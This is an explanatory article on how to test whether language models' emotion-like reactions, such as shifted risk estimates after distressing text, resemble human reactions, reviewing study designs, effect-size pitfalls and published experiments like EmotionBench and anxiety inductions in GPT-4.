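# How to test whether an AI system's emotion-like reactions resemble human reactions

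## What the test compares

Language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model receives distressing news or an insult, its next answers sometimes change as a person's might. For instance, its estimates may become gloomier or its wording sharper. An *emotion-like reaction* is a change in a system's outputs or internal activity that follows an emotional stimulus and resembles what emotion produces in people. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

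Suppose a researcher opens two new conversations with the same model. One begins with a message from a user whose mother died that morning during a hip operation. The other begins with a message of the same length from a user whose mother had a hip X-ray that morning and came home. In both conversations, the researcher then asks, in identical words, how likely a serious fire is within ten years at a warehouse that stores paint and cleaning fluid, on a scale from 0 to 100. If, over many such conversations, the answers average 38 after the message about the death and 31 after the other, the 7-point gap may be an emotion-like reaction, since people also tend to judge unrelated risks more pessimistically after reading something upsetting.

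Each of these conversations is an *instance*, which starts fresh with no memory of any other. *Paired instances* are two instances that receive identical material except for the stimulus being tested. A *run* is one complete pass through the test in one instance.

### Restarting the same conversation

A language model works from text called its *context*, which contains the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. It uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation also depends on the model's *weights*, which are numbers fixed by training. An answer therefore depends only on the weights, the context and chance in picking tokens. Opening a new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. Some products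 keep notes on earlier conversations and insert them into new ones, so a tester has to switch this memory off.

A model that has read about a death can be compared with an identical copy that has not. This is impossible with a person, so psychologists either assign volunteers to two groups at random, which leaves individual differences in the data as noise, or test the same volunteers twice, in which case the first round may affect the second. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) builds an evidence standard on this difference. A person's baseline is a population norm or the person's own earlier functioning, whereas a model's baseline is the copy that never received the inducing text. Because the copy differs in nothing else, a single comparison establishes both that something changed and that the text changed it. The paper addresses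 claims that a model is anxious, depressed or helpless, but the reasoning also applies to milder reactions. Most of the 43 published studies in the paper's audit had made this sort of comparison, so the design is already common.

The reaction also ends with the conversation. A message in the context does not change the model's weights, so a new instance is unaffected by what an earlier one received, whereas a person who gets bad news in one conversation is still affected by it in the next. The test therefore examines a temporary effect of text that is still in the context, and it cannot support conclusions about lasting moods.

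Comparison with the identical copy can show that the message made the difference, but not which part of the message did. Emotional conversations tend to run longer than factual ones, for example, and length alone might alter a model's answers. *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) therefore uses three versions of each case. The first gives the facts with minimal context, the second spreads the same facts over several turns without emotion, and the third keeps those facts and that number of turns but adds expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. The difference between the model's answers to the second and third versions estimates the effect of the emotional expression. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of test texts, applies the same principle to short scenes. In one, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and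 his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. Each scene has a neutral counterpart that keeps the characters, setting, objects, sentence structure and approximate word count, but replaces whatever made the situation emotional with something routine.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

The software picks each token in a step called *sampling*, which usually involves a random draw. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1.0 the software draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computed, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Two instances with identical contexts can therefore answer the warehouse question with 30 and 40, so a difference of that size between two single replies in a test would not show that the stimulus had an effect.

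Setting the temperature to 0 only partly removes the random variation in a model's answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why models that run on shared servers still vary at that setting. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can alter the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the order of addition can change with the batch size. Some of the resulting tiny differences are enough to change which token ranks highest. To the user, this variation is effectively random, even though every step on the server is deterministic.

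For this reason, Schulz and Scheuber compare repeated runs rather than single replies. A test compares two collections of answers, each with its own average and spread.

### The character that answers

Developers train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. Predicting this text requires some grasp of emotion, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. In the next stage, *post-training*, developers give the model its assistant character, which is typically helpful, polite and even-tempered. They cannot specify how the character should behave in every situation, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* suggests that the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human response it learned in the first stage.

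A model trained on many descriptions of people receiving bad news can produce a fitting answer from them, so testers can expect some resemblance from the start. The assistant's trained manner may also hide a reaction or imitate one. Condolences after the message about the mother are good manners, and a tester can infer little from them about whether the model's estimate of the fire risk will change. Because post-training differs between developers and between versions, a result applies only to the particular model tested.

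### Valence, arousal and appraisal

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence and arousal. *Valence* runs from pleasant to unpleasant. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes *arousal* as running from alert to sleepy. Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, anger and anxiety are unpleasant and high in arousal, and happiness is pleasant and moderate in arousal.

These two coordinates miss differences that have large effects on behaviour. Fear and anger are close together on both scales, yet they have opposite effects on judgments of risk. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes experiments in which fearful people made pessimistic judgments about future events and angry people made optimistic ones. The two emotions differ in *appraisal*, the evaluation of a situation from which an emotion arises.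 They involve different judgments of how certain an outcome is and how much control anyone has over it, and in those experiments these judgments accounted for the effect on optimism. Appraisal also explains why one event can produce different emotions. A traffic jam may infuriate a driver who is late for an appointment and leave one with a free afternoon indifferent. A test that records only whether a model's answers became more negative could not distinguish a fear-like reaction from an anger-like one.

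Emotions also differ in their source. *Integral* emotion is about the thing being judged, such as fear of losing money when choosing between investments. *Incidental* emotion carries over from something unrelated, such as fear about giving a speech when choosing between the same investments. The warehouse question tests for an incidental effect, because a death during a hip operation is unrelated to paint. If the researcher had asked about the risks of hip operations instead, the message would have been informative as well as upsetting, and a higher estimate might reflect only the new information.

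In a classic 1983 experiment on incidental emotion and risk, Johnson and Tversky gave people newspaper stories that induced a positive or negative mood, then asked them to estimate how many people die of various causes. Participants who had read negative stories gave more pessimistic estimates, and Lerner and colleagues note that it made no difference whether the story resembled the cause of death being estimated. This second finding is the useful one for a comparison with a model, because readers who had only learned something from the stories should have revised the related estimates most.

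### Four claims of likeness

Saying that a model reacted "like a person" can mean any of four things, and readers can easily mistake evidence for a weaker claim as support for a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. To support it, a researcher needs a difference between paired instances that is too large to be due to sampling, and a human experiment that made the same comparison. This is still weak evidence, because a shift can only go up or down, so a model whose answers shifted for an unrelated reason would agree with people about half the time. Agreement on twelve independent measures would be much stronger evidence, since it would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of occurring under the same assumption.

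A claim about size is a claim that the model's shift is about as large as the human one. Testing it requires human results from the same question and answer scale, preferably with the same texts. Researchers commonly divide a shift by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers, which works well enough when both groups are people. However, repeated runs of one model may vary far less than answers from different people. If human answers to the warehouse question had a spread of 20 points and the model's runs had a spread of 4, the same shift of 7 points would count as 0.35 for the people and 1.75 for the model. It is therefore safer to compare the shifts in points on the original scale and report both spreads beside them.

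A more demanding claim is that the model follows the human pattern across situations, meaning that its reaction appears, reverses and is absent in the same situations as people's. For risk estimates, this would mean pessimism after fear, optimism after anger and no change after a dull text of the same length. One published experiment cannot establish this claim. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of a test item, and model and human answers then diverged noticeably. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on human responses from psychological studies. Their work concerns the use of models as stand-ins for participants in general, but it applies to emotion tests too. A match on one item does not reliably predict a match on the next, so each new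 situation needs its own human data.

An experiment by Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. They had six small models write a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and then rate the emotion's valence and arousal, with 40 runs for each emotion. The ratings fell in roughly the same regions as human ratings, although the models rated anger and anxiety higher in arousal than people do. The ratings therefore resembled human ones in direction but differed in size. The models may also have simply been recognising the emotion in a text they had just written.

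Four of the models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks. Two decks offer large gains but even larger losses, and the other two offer small gains that pay off in the long run. The game, the sequence of payoffs and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events) were the same with and without the emotional scene, and the temperature was 1.0. In the human study used for comparison, happy players improved sharply early on and sad players improved more gradually. The models showed no stable average effect of emotion, and in most comparisons the random variation between runs was much larger than any difference. Anger changed how many decks some models tried in the first ten rounds, but not in a consistent direction. In the simplest version of the set-up, the two Qwen models explored less, while GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B tended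 to explore more. Human-like ratings were therefore not accompanied by human-like decisions, at least in models of this size and with this number of games.

The strongest claim is that the reaction works through a similar process, meaning that similar steps lead from the stimulus to the behaviour. No amount of matching behaviour is enough to show this, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber draw this point from research on learned helplessness, the passivity of animals that have received shocks they could not escape. According to one theory, these animals have learned that their actions are useless; according to another, passivity is the default, and only animals that can control the shocks learn something. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, and for decades researchers could not decide between them. Experimenters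 then silenced a brain region in rats while the rats could still control the shocks. The rats later behaved as passively as if they had never had control, which only the second theory predicted.

The equivalent for a language model is to intervene on its internal activity in a way that makes rival explanations predict different results. Evidence this strong is scarce. In Schulz and Scheuber's audit of 43 studies, only three tested a named theory of a human process against competing theories, and none of the three was conclusive.

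The four claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A model might reproduce the human pattern of reactions at half the human size, and a process shared by two systems might produce weaker reactions in one than in the other. Researchers should therefore state which claim they are testing and give evidence for that claim.

None of the four comparisons settles whether the system feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists what happens when a hiker meets a grizzly bear: an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these are essential, and no definition of emotion is generally accepted. Tests on a language model can examine its choices and wording, and perhaps something that functions as an evaluation.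 Resemblance in these respects does not entail that the model has the unpleasant feeling. Anthropic gives the same caveat about its own measurements of a model's internal activity.

### The steps of a test

1. Choose a human reaction for which good experimental results exist. These results are the *human benchmark*.
2. Write the *induction*, the material meant to bring the reaction about, and a neutral version that differs from it only in emotional content.
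3. Open fresh instances and give each of them one of the two versions.
4. Confirm with a separate measurement, the *manipulation check*, that the induction produced the intended reaction.
5. Put the same question or task to every instance and record the answers.
6. Repeat for a number of runs fixed in advance.
7. Compare the difference between the two sets of answers with the human benchmark, in direction, in size and, with further stimuli, in pattern.
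8. Where the model's internal activity is accessible, test whether the process is similar too.

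## Choosing the human reaction to compare with

Researchers can't tell from the 7-point gap in the warehouse example whether the AI system reacts as people do until people have answered the same question. For the comparison, they should choose a human reaction that occurs reliably, that psychologists have measured with a task a language model can also do, and for which the original answers are available. Some famous effects do not occur reliably.

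### A disputed effect: disgust and moral condemnation

In 2005, the psychologists Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The volunteers then read short accounts of wrongdoing, half of which contained the word, and judged the behaviour in that half more immoral. Other researchers reported similar results with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk and a disgusting film clip. The usual conclusion was that disgust makes moral judgments harsher even when its source is unrelated to the act.

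Landy and Goodwin (2015) tested this conclusion in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of all available studies. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Across 50 experiments the average was d = 0.11, a small effect. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, a sign that experiments finding no effect had tended to stay unpublished. Correcting the published results for this bias lowered the estimate to -0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.12 to 0.10. Participants' moral judgments changed very little even though the inductions had mostly worked, since the great majority of the studies reported successful checks that participants felt disgusted.

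An effect of 0.11 is also too small for an ordinary experiment to detect reliably. The studies Landy and Goodwin collected had about 100 participants on average. With 50 people in each group, an experiment has less than a one in ten chance of finding a true effect of that size. An 80% chance would require about 1,300 people per group. A single study is therefore weak evidence, whether its result is positive or negative.

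Even where an effect appears, disgust may not be the cause. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had participants judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice-water group gave the most severe judgments, so general discomfort could explain some results previously attributed to disgust. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, a later paper, still treats it as an open question whether the effects of unrelated disgust can be replicated or are specific to disgust.

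If a model condemns wrongdoing more harshly after reading a disgusting story, whether it seems to have reacted like a person depends on which human paper the researcher chose for comparison. The reaction matches the result of the 2005 experiment, but the corrected meta-analysis found that people on average do not react this way.

The effect of fear on risk-taking is a safer choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses indicating that fear and anxiety reduce risk-taking, while anger, and to a lesser extent happiness, increases it. The size of the effect varies between tasks, so a tester still needs human results from the task the model will do.

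### Tasks that a model can do, and data that a tester can use

A text-only model cannot smell a spray or put its hand in ice water. This matters especially for disgust, because Landy and Goodwin found the largest effects in experiments that used smells and tastes. Replacing a smell with a written description changes the experiment, so the tester should look for human studies that also used written descriptions. The outcome must work in text too, as ratings, choices between gambles, and decisions to accept or reject an offer do. Heart rate and facial expression have no obvious equivalent.

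Published summaries often leave out details needed for a comparison. An article may report that an effect was statistically significant and give a value of d, but omit the average answer to each question. Landy and Goodwin had to ask some researchers for missing statistics before they could calculate effect sizes. With the individual answers, a tester can calculate averages on the original scale, see how much people differed, and check whether one unusual story produced most of the effect.

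Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2016), in *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*, released data from a project in which independent laboratories repeated experiments before the original findings were published. Any of those effects that held up would have better support than an effect shown only in a single famous experiment.

If suitable data do not exist, collecting them can be inexpensive. EmotionBench, a large early comparison of models with people, paid £0.30 for each of its 1,266 questionnaire responses, or about £380 in total before platform fees.

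### EmotionBench: the same questionnaire before and after

Huang, Lam and colleagues built EmotionBench from 428 situations they found in 18 psychology papers (*Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, 2023). The peer-reviewed version, *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are a weak guide to current systems, but the test design is still a useful template.

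The situations cover eight emotions: anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. Huang and colleagues sorted the situations into 36 groups, such as driving incidents for anger and broken promises for guilt. They used the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire with ten words for pleasant feelings and ten for unpleasant ones. Respondents rate each word from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each run from 10 to 50. Each participant completed the questionnaire, imagined being the main character in a situation, and completed it again. About 35 people responded to each group of situations. Seven models received the same situations and questionnaire, with ten runs per situation.

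On average, people's negative score rose by 10.4 points, from 13.6 to 24.0, and their positive score fell by 5.1, from 28.0 to 22.9. The positive score fell in all seven models. The negative score rose in all of them except GPT-3.5-Turbo, where it hardly changed on average (+0.2) although the positive score fell by 15.4.

GPT-4's scores changed much more than people's did, but much of the difference came from its starting scores. Its negative score rose by 22.2 and its positive score fell by 27.6. Before reading anything, GPT-4 gave the lowest possible rating to every unpleasant feeling and almost the highest to every pleasant one, for totals of 10.0 and 49.8. After it read the situations, its positive score was 22.2, very close to the human 22.9. Reporting only the changes would hide this similarity. The agreement in direction is also weaker evidence of resemblance, because a negative score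 that starts at 10 cannot fall.

In one group of jealousy situations, some models clearly differed from people. In one example, the reader has paid $1,150 for a laptop and an acquaintance reports buying the same one for $650. People's negative scores rose by 6.9 points in these situations, while the score of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell by 9.7 and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell by 22.1. GPT-4's negative score rose by 8.1, close to the human figure, according to Huang and colleagues' own table, although they describe this as a failure of all the models.

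They also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo eight other questionnaires, one for each emotion, in which respondents rate how far they agree with statements that are not directly about their current feelings. Only the depression score changed significantly, and the researchers concluded that the model could not connect a situation with others that evoke the same emotion. But no human participants took these questionnaires after reading the situations, so the result cannot show that the model differs from people. For example, one item on the anger questionnaire is about whether the respondent sometimes cannot control the urge to strike someone, and a person who has just imagined an argumentative classmate might well give the same answer as before.

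### Predicting a feeling and reacting to it

A person can know that a photograph of a snake frightens most people without being frightened by it. Likewise, a model may predict human feelings well without any change in its own later answers. Some studies of "emotional alignment" measure only how well the model predicts these feelings.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings of words and images with existing ratings from large groups of people. A typical question was how strongly the word "respectful" relates to happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5. For single words, the correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and the human averages was 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and 0.79 for arousal. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together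 perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.)

These results are useful for choosing stimuli, because they suggest that the model recognises the emotional content of a word or picture much as people do. They are not evidence of an emotion-like reaction, because the model was rating the stimulus itself and could have learned from its training text how people describe words and pictures. A test for a reaction has to measure something else after the stimulus, such as the estimate of the warehouse fire.

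Predictions are also less accurate for some emotions than for others. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen compared six models with 106 people who had read 11 short stories. Four open models predicted the intensity of basic emotions such as happiness and fear fairly well, accounting for 60 to 68% of the variation in human ratings. For anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, they accounted for only 18 to 37%.

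EmotionBench tests something between prediction and reaction. It tells the model to imagine being the main character and then asks about feelings, so a model could answer by working out what such a character would feel. People received the same instruction, so the comparison is fair, but it compares imagined feelings.

Another set of runs can help separate the two. Testers can ask instances that have not received the upsetting message to predict how people who had read it would answer the warehouse question. If the instances predict a shift of 15 points, and the model's own answers also shift by 15 points after the message but people's answers shift by 7, the model has probably applied its beliefs about emotional people. The most informative human effects here are ones that most people would not guess.

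### Emotion and moral judgment: too few people for the comparison

Saim and Jiang reported in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (April 2026) that adding an emotion word to a description could change a model's moral verdict. They mainly used everyday dilemmas that people tend to disagree about, taking 4,678 of them from an online forum. They had GPT-5.1 write two more versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder might begin "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

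Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings of how acceptable actions were, and negative emotions mostly lowered them. The smallest models' ratings changed most. Qwen-3-8B's average rating rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse, a negative emotion, raised the ratings, and relief, a positive one, lowered them.

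Saim and Jiang also used a second dataset of reasonable and unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. When a negative emotion was added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups of claims, and GPT-5.1 did so in 3 to 4%. The paper's headline figure, that emotion reversed up to 20% of judgments, comes from the Llama result.

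Four people rated 100 of the forum dilemmas in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but four people are too few to establish this. One annotator's average fell by 0.26 with negative emotions and another's rose by 0.85. Treating the annotators as a sample of people in general, the 95% confidence interval for the average change with negative emotions runs from about -0.5 to +1.0 points. Five of the seven models had average changes within that range. The data suggest that Qwen-3-8B's large drop is unlike the human response, but they do not show whether GPT-5.1 differs from people. The annotators did not rate the second dataset, so there is no human figure to compare with the 20%.

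The experiment also differs from a test of incidental emotion, because the emotion belongs to the narrator and a rater may treat it as evidence about the act. Someone who feels remorse has at least recognised that the act might be wrong, and a rater can take this into account without feeling anything. The right human benchmark is therefore research on how people judge remorseful wrongdoers, rather than experiments that make the judge feel sad or disgusted.

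### Which human patterns appeared in "Sparks of Rationality"

In their January 2026 paper, Tak and colleagues compared a model with many published human effects at once. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its "thinking" mode on, so it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They induced emotion through *in-context priming* and *representation-level steering*. In priming, the prompt gives the model an emotional persona or story and asks it to simulate the feeling. In steering, the researchers change the model's internal activity directly.

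| Task | Human pattern | Result in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble or certain payment | Fear reduces gambling and anger increases it | Same directions with both methods |
| Known or unknown odds | Sadness weakens the preference for known odds | Same direction with steering, opposite with priming |
| Accepting unfair offers | Sadness and disgust increase rejections | Same direction |
| Sharing money with a stranger | Sadness increases giving | Same direction |
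| Legal blame | Anger increases punishment | Same direction |
| Judging a case with a stereotype cue | Anger increases reliance on the stereotype and sadness reduces it | No reliable change |
| Welfare payments | Anger reduces them and sadness increases them | No reliable change with priming; both emotions increased them with steering |
| Buying and selling prices | Sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices | No reliable change in the gap between the prices |

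The model's behaviour sometimes changed in the same direction as people's but still differed greatly from theirs. When prompted to be afraid, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds, whereas frightened people still respond to the size of the prize. Steering changed the model's behaviour less, and it still gambled more as the expected payoff improved. Tak and colleagues consider this pattern more human-like, although the effects of steering were less reliable.

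Before inducing any emotion, a tester should check that the neutral model behaves roughly like neutral people on the task. Otherwise a failure to reproduce the emotional effect is hard to interpret. The last row shows this problem. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it, a tendency called the *endowment effect*, and sadness can reverse this gap. Qwen3-4B's selling prices were lower than its buying prices even in the neutral condition, so the usual gap wasn't there for sadness to reverse.

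The result for stereotypes may have a similar explanation. Anger is thought to make people rely more on stereotypes by making them think less carefully. Tak and colleagues suggest that anger may have had little of this effect on the model because the model wrote out its reasoning in every condition.

They also found that disgust increased moral condemnation with both methods. Their paper acknowledges that the size and reliability of the human effect are disputed, so this result should not count as a match.

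### Why standardised effects mislead

Tak and colleagues summarise their results with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. Psychologists use such measures to compare experiments that used different scales.

The same shift in points can give a much larger effect size (d) in a model than in people, because the model's answers may vary less across repeated runs. A 10-point shift gives d = 1 if people's answers have a standard deviation of 10, but d = 5 if the model's have a standard deviation of 2.

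The two standard deviations measure different things. People differ in temperament, experience and how they use a rating scale, and each person would also answer slightly differently on another occasion. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a human sample includes both sources:

variance across people = variance between persons + variance within a person

Repeated runs of one model use the same weights and prompt, so their answers vary only because of sampling and anything the tester deliberately changes, such as the order of the questions. The runs resemble one person answering the same question many times with no memory of having answered before. A thousand runs give a precise average for that model and prompt, but they can't be treated as a thousand participants or used to infer how another model would answer.

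Ogg and colleagues ran each model twenty times at a temperature of 1.0 and treated the runs as participants. In every comparison, the runs varied less than people did. EmotionBench used a temperature of 0 and a different question order in each run, and GPT-4's scores varied so little that d becomes extremely large. People's positive score fell by 5.1 points, and dividing by their initial standard deviation of 8.7 gives a d of about 0.6. GPT-4's fell by 27.6 points with an initial standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a d of about 34.5. GPT-4's change was therefore roughly five times the human one in points, but almost sixty times as large in standardised units. For the negative score, GPT-4's initial standard deviation was 0.0, so d is undefined.

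A tester can even change d without changing the reaction. Lowering the temperature usually makes the answers more alike, which raises d even if the average shift stays the same.

Shifts in points avoid these problems and should be reported with the starting averages and standard deviations. If a human study gives only d, multiplying d by the study's standard deviation gives the shift in points. For example, on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the disgust effect of 0.11 would be about 0.17 points. If the human and model experiments used different scales, no conversion is entirely reliable, so it is best to collect new human answers on the model's scale.

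### Comparing profiles across situations

A model's average shift can match the human average even if the model reacts too strongly to half the situations and too weakly to the rest. A *profile* avoids this problem by listing the shift for each situation, for people and for the model. The table below gives the change in the negative score for six of the 36 groups in EmotionBench.

| Situation | People | GPT-4 | Text-Davinci-003 |
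|---|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | +18.2 | +21.8 | +13.1 |
| Chronic stress | +17.5 | +31.6 | +16.5 |
| Death of a loved one | +14.8 | +17.6 | +11.2 |
| Failure of an important goal | +10.1 | +29.8 | +17.4 |
| Someone else's bargain | +6.9 | +8.1 | -9.7 |
| Winter | +3.5 | +15.6 | +9.1 |

The death of a loved one affected people more than failing to reach a goal did. Both models showed the opposite order, as did all three LLaMA models. Averaging over all the situations would hide this difference.

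Across all 36 groups, GPT-4's shifts correlated somewhat more closely with the human shifts than Text-Davinci-003's did (about 0.55 compared with about 0.43). But Text-Davinci-003's average rise was closer to the human average, at 11.6 points compared with 10.4 for people, while GPT-4's was about twice the human figure. Which model is more like a person therefore depends on whether the comparison is of the pattern across groups or the average size of the shift.

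A correlation is a convenient summary of a profile, but it ignores the size of the shifts. A model whose shifts were all three times the human ones would have a correlation of 1. A correlation can also depend heavily on a few situations. For Text-Davinci-003, it falls from 0.43 to about 0.30 without the two jealousy groups that concern other people's bargains. Researchers should therefore report the individual shifts alongside the correlation.

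A tester should also choose situations that vary widely in how strongly people react to them, including some that leave people almost unmoved. In the study by Hota and colleagues, the open models accounted for less of the variation in anxiety, despair, irritation and rage than in the basic emotions, even though their typical error was smaller, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 or 0.09. This is probably because human ratings of those four emotions differed little from story to story, which left little variation to predict.

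Human averages also contain error, so with about 35 people per group of situations, even a perfect imitation of human reactions would not reach a correlation of 1. A tester can split the human participants at random into two halves and correlate their profiles to see roughly how well people agree with each other, and so how high a model could reasonably score. Claiming that the human and model shifts also match in size requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between them is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

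## Inducing an emotion-like reaction

With a human benchmark chosen, a tester needs an induction. Researchers have mostly used five kinds:

- telling the model which emotion it has, as in "you are angry"
- having it read a distressing narrative
- having it imagine a scene, without naming the emotion the scene should evoke
- changing the user's tone while the task stays the same
- treating the model itself badly, for example by repeatedly rejecting its work

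Instructing a model to be angry tests something different from having a user reject its work. The model can follow the instruction simply by writing angry sentences, whereas the rejection includes no instruction about emotion.

### The first anxiety inductions

In an early experiment, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious and, for a neutral condition, about 100 words on a fact they knew. These texts were then placed before the items of an anxiety questionnaire. It has 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with answers from "almost never" to "almost always".

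The researchers started with twelve models and kept six. The others' answers depended too much on the order of the options or the wording of the statements to show whether a text had any effect. In all six models, anxiety scores were higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones, but in only four were they higher than with no text. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon-40b-instruct, already averaged 3.14 and 3.21 on the four-point scale without any text.

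Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested for social bias, because anxious people rely more on stereotypes. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that there is not enough information. Anxious texts and neutral texts about an ordinary fact both made biased answers more common than no text did, and their effects were indistinguishable. After allowing for the questionnaire score, the odds of a biased answer were about 1.9 times as high with an anxious text as with no text, and 2.0 times as high with a neutral one. Without the neutral condition, the researchers might have attributed the increase to anxiety.

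The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is a weaker relationship, in which texts that produced higher anxiety scores also tended to produce more biased answers. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not show this pattern, possibly because their training data included the bias questions. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4's training data did.

### Distressing narratives

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 first-person accounts, about 300 words each, of traumatic experiences. The accounts described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military trauma. GPT-4 then rated 20 statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. In another condition, it read a relaxation exercise after the account.

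| Condition | Runs | Average anxiety score |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 5 | 30.8 |
| Traumatic narrative | 25 (5 for each of 5 narratives) | 67.8 |
| Narrative, then relaxation exercise | 25 (1 for each combination of 5 narratives and 5 exercises) | 44.4 |

In people, a score of up to 37 means no or low anxiety, and a score of 45 or more means high anxiety. The exercises removed a little under two-thirds of the increase, but their effect varied widely. After the military narrative, which had raised the average to 77.2, the exercises left scores between 45 and 70. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written specifically for chatbots, brought the average down to 35.6. Neutral texts raised anxiety less than any of the narratives and lowered it less than any of the exercises.

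The researchers set the temperature to 0 and shuffled the answer options between runs. Differences between runs of the same narrative therefore mainly show how sensitive GPT-4 was to the order of the options. They provide little evidence about how the reaction would vary with other wordings or in other models.

GPT-4 could also have answered the anxiety questionnaire for the story's narrator rather than for itself. The researchers told it to answer for its "current state", but the statement "I am tense" came straight after a story in which "I" was the victim of an attack or an accident. Asking GPT-4 to estimate the fire risk at a warehouse would avoid this ambiguity, because the narrator's feelings have no bearing on the answer.

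*Large language models as models of human psychopathology* (Wekenborg and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, June 2026) extended this design to more emotions and more models. The researchers used standard prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, according to *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), a press release from their university, TU Dresden. The prompts raised the ratings of these states, on a scale from 0 to 100, in most of the models, according to WBRZ's *Scientists say AI mimicking emotions could be a low-risk way to test* (2026). A breathing exercise lowered the ratings again.

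Wekenborg and colleagues also had a model complete sentences, and it completed them more negatively after a sadness induction. Depressed people show a similar bias. This is better evidence than a rating because the task does not involve reporting feelings. However, language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so sad words in the context make further sad words more likely. A shift in a choice or a numerical estimate would be harder to explain this way.

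Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* collects outside experts' comments on the experiment. One of them, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, thought that five runs per condition at a temperature of 0.5 were too few for some of the reported percentages. He also pointed out that only one model did the sentence completion task, and that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the breathing exercise. He thought that using GPT-4 to help write the prompts made it harder to tell an induced state from a well-played role.

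### Instructions to feel or to imagine

Telling a model that it is anxious tests whether it can portray an anxious character. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers instructed GPT-4 to mimic either an anxious or a non-anxious state while it exchanged messages with people. The anxious version sent many more negative messages (d = 1.58) and far fewer positive ones (d = -2.93). Comparing the messages was a sensible check for a study of how people respond to the two characters, but the difference would be poor evidence of an emotion-like reaction because the model was following an instruction.

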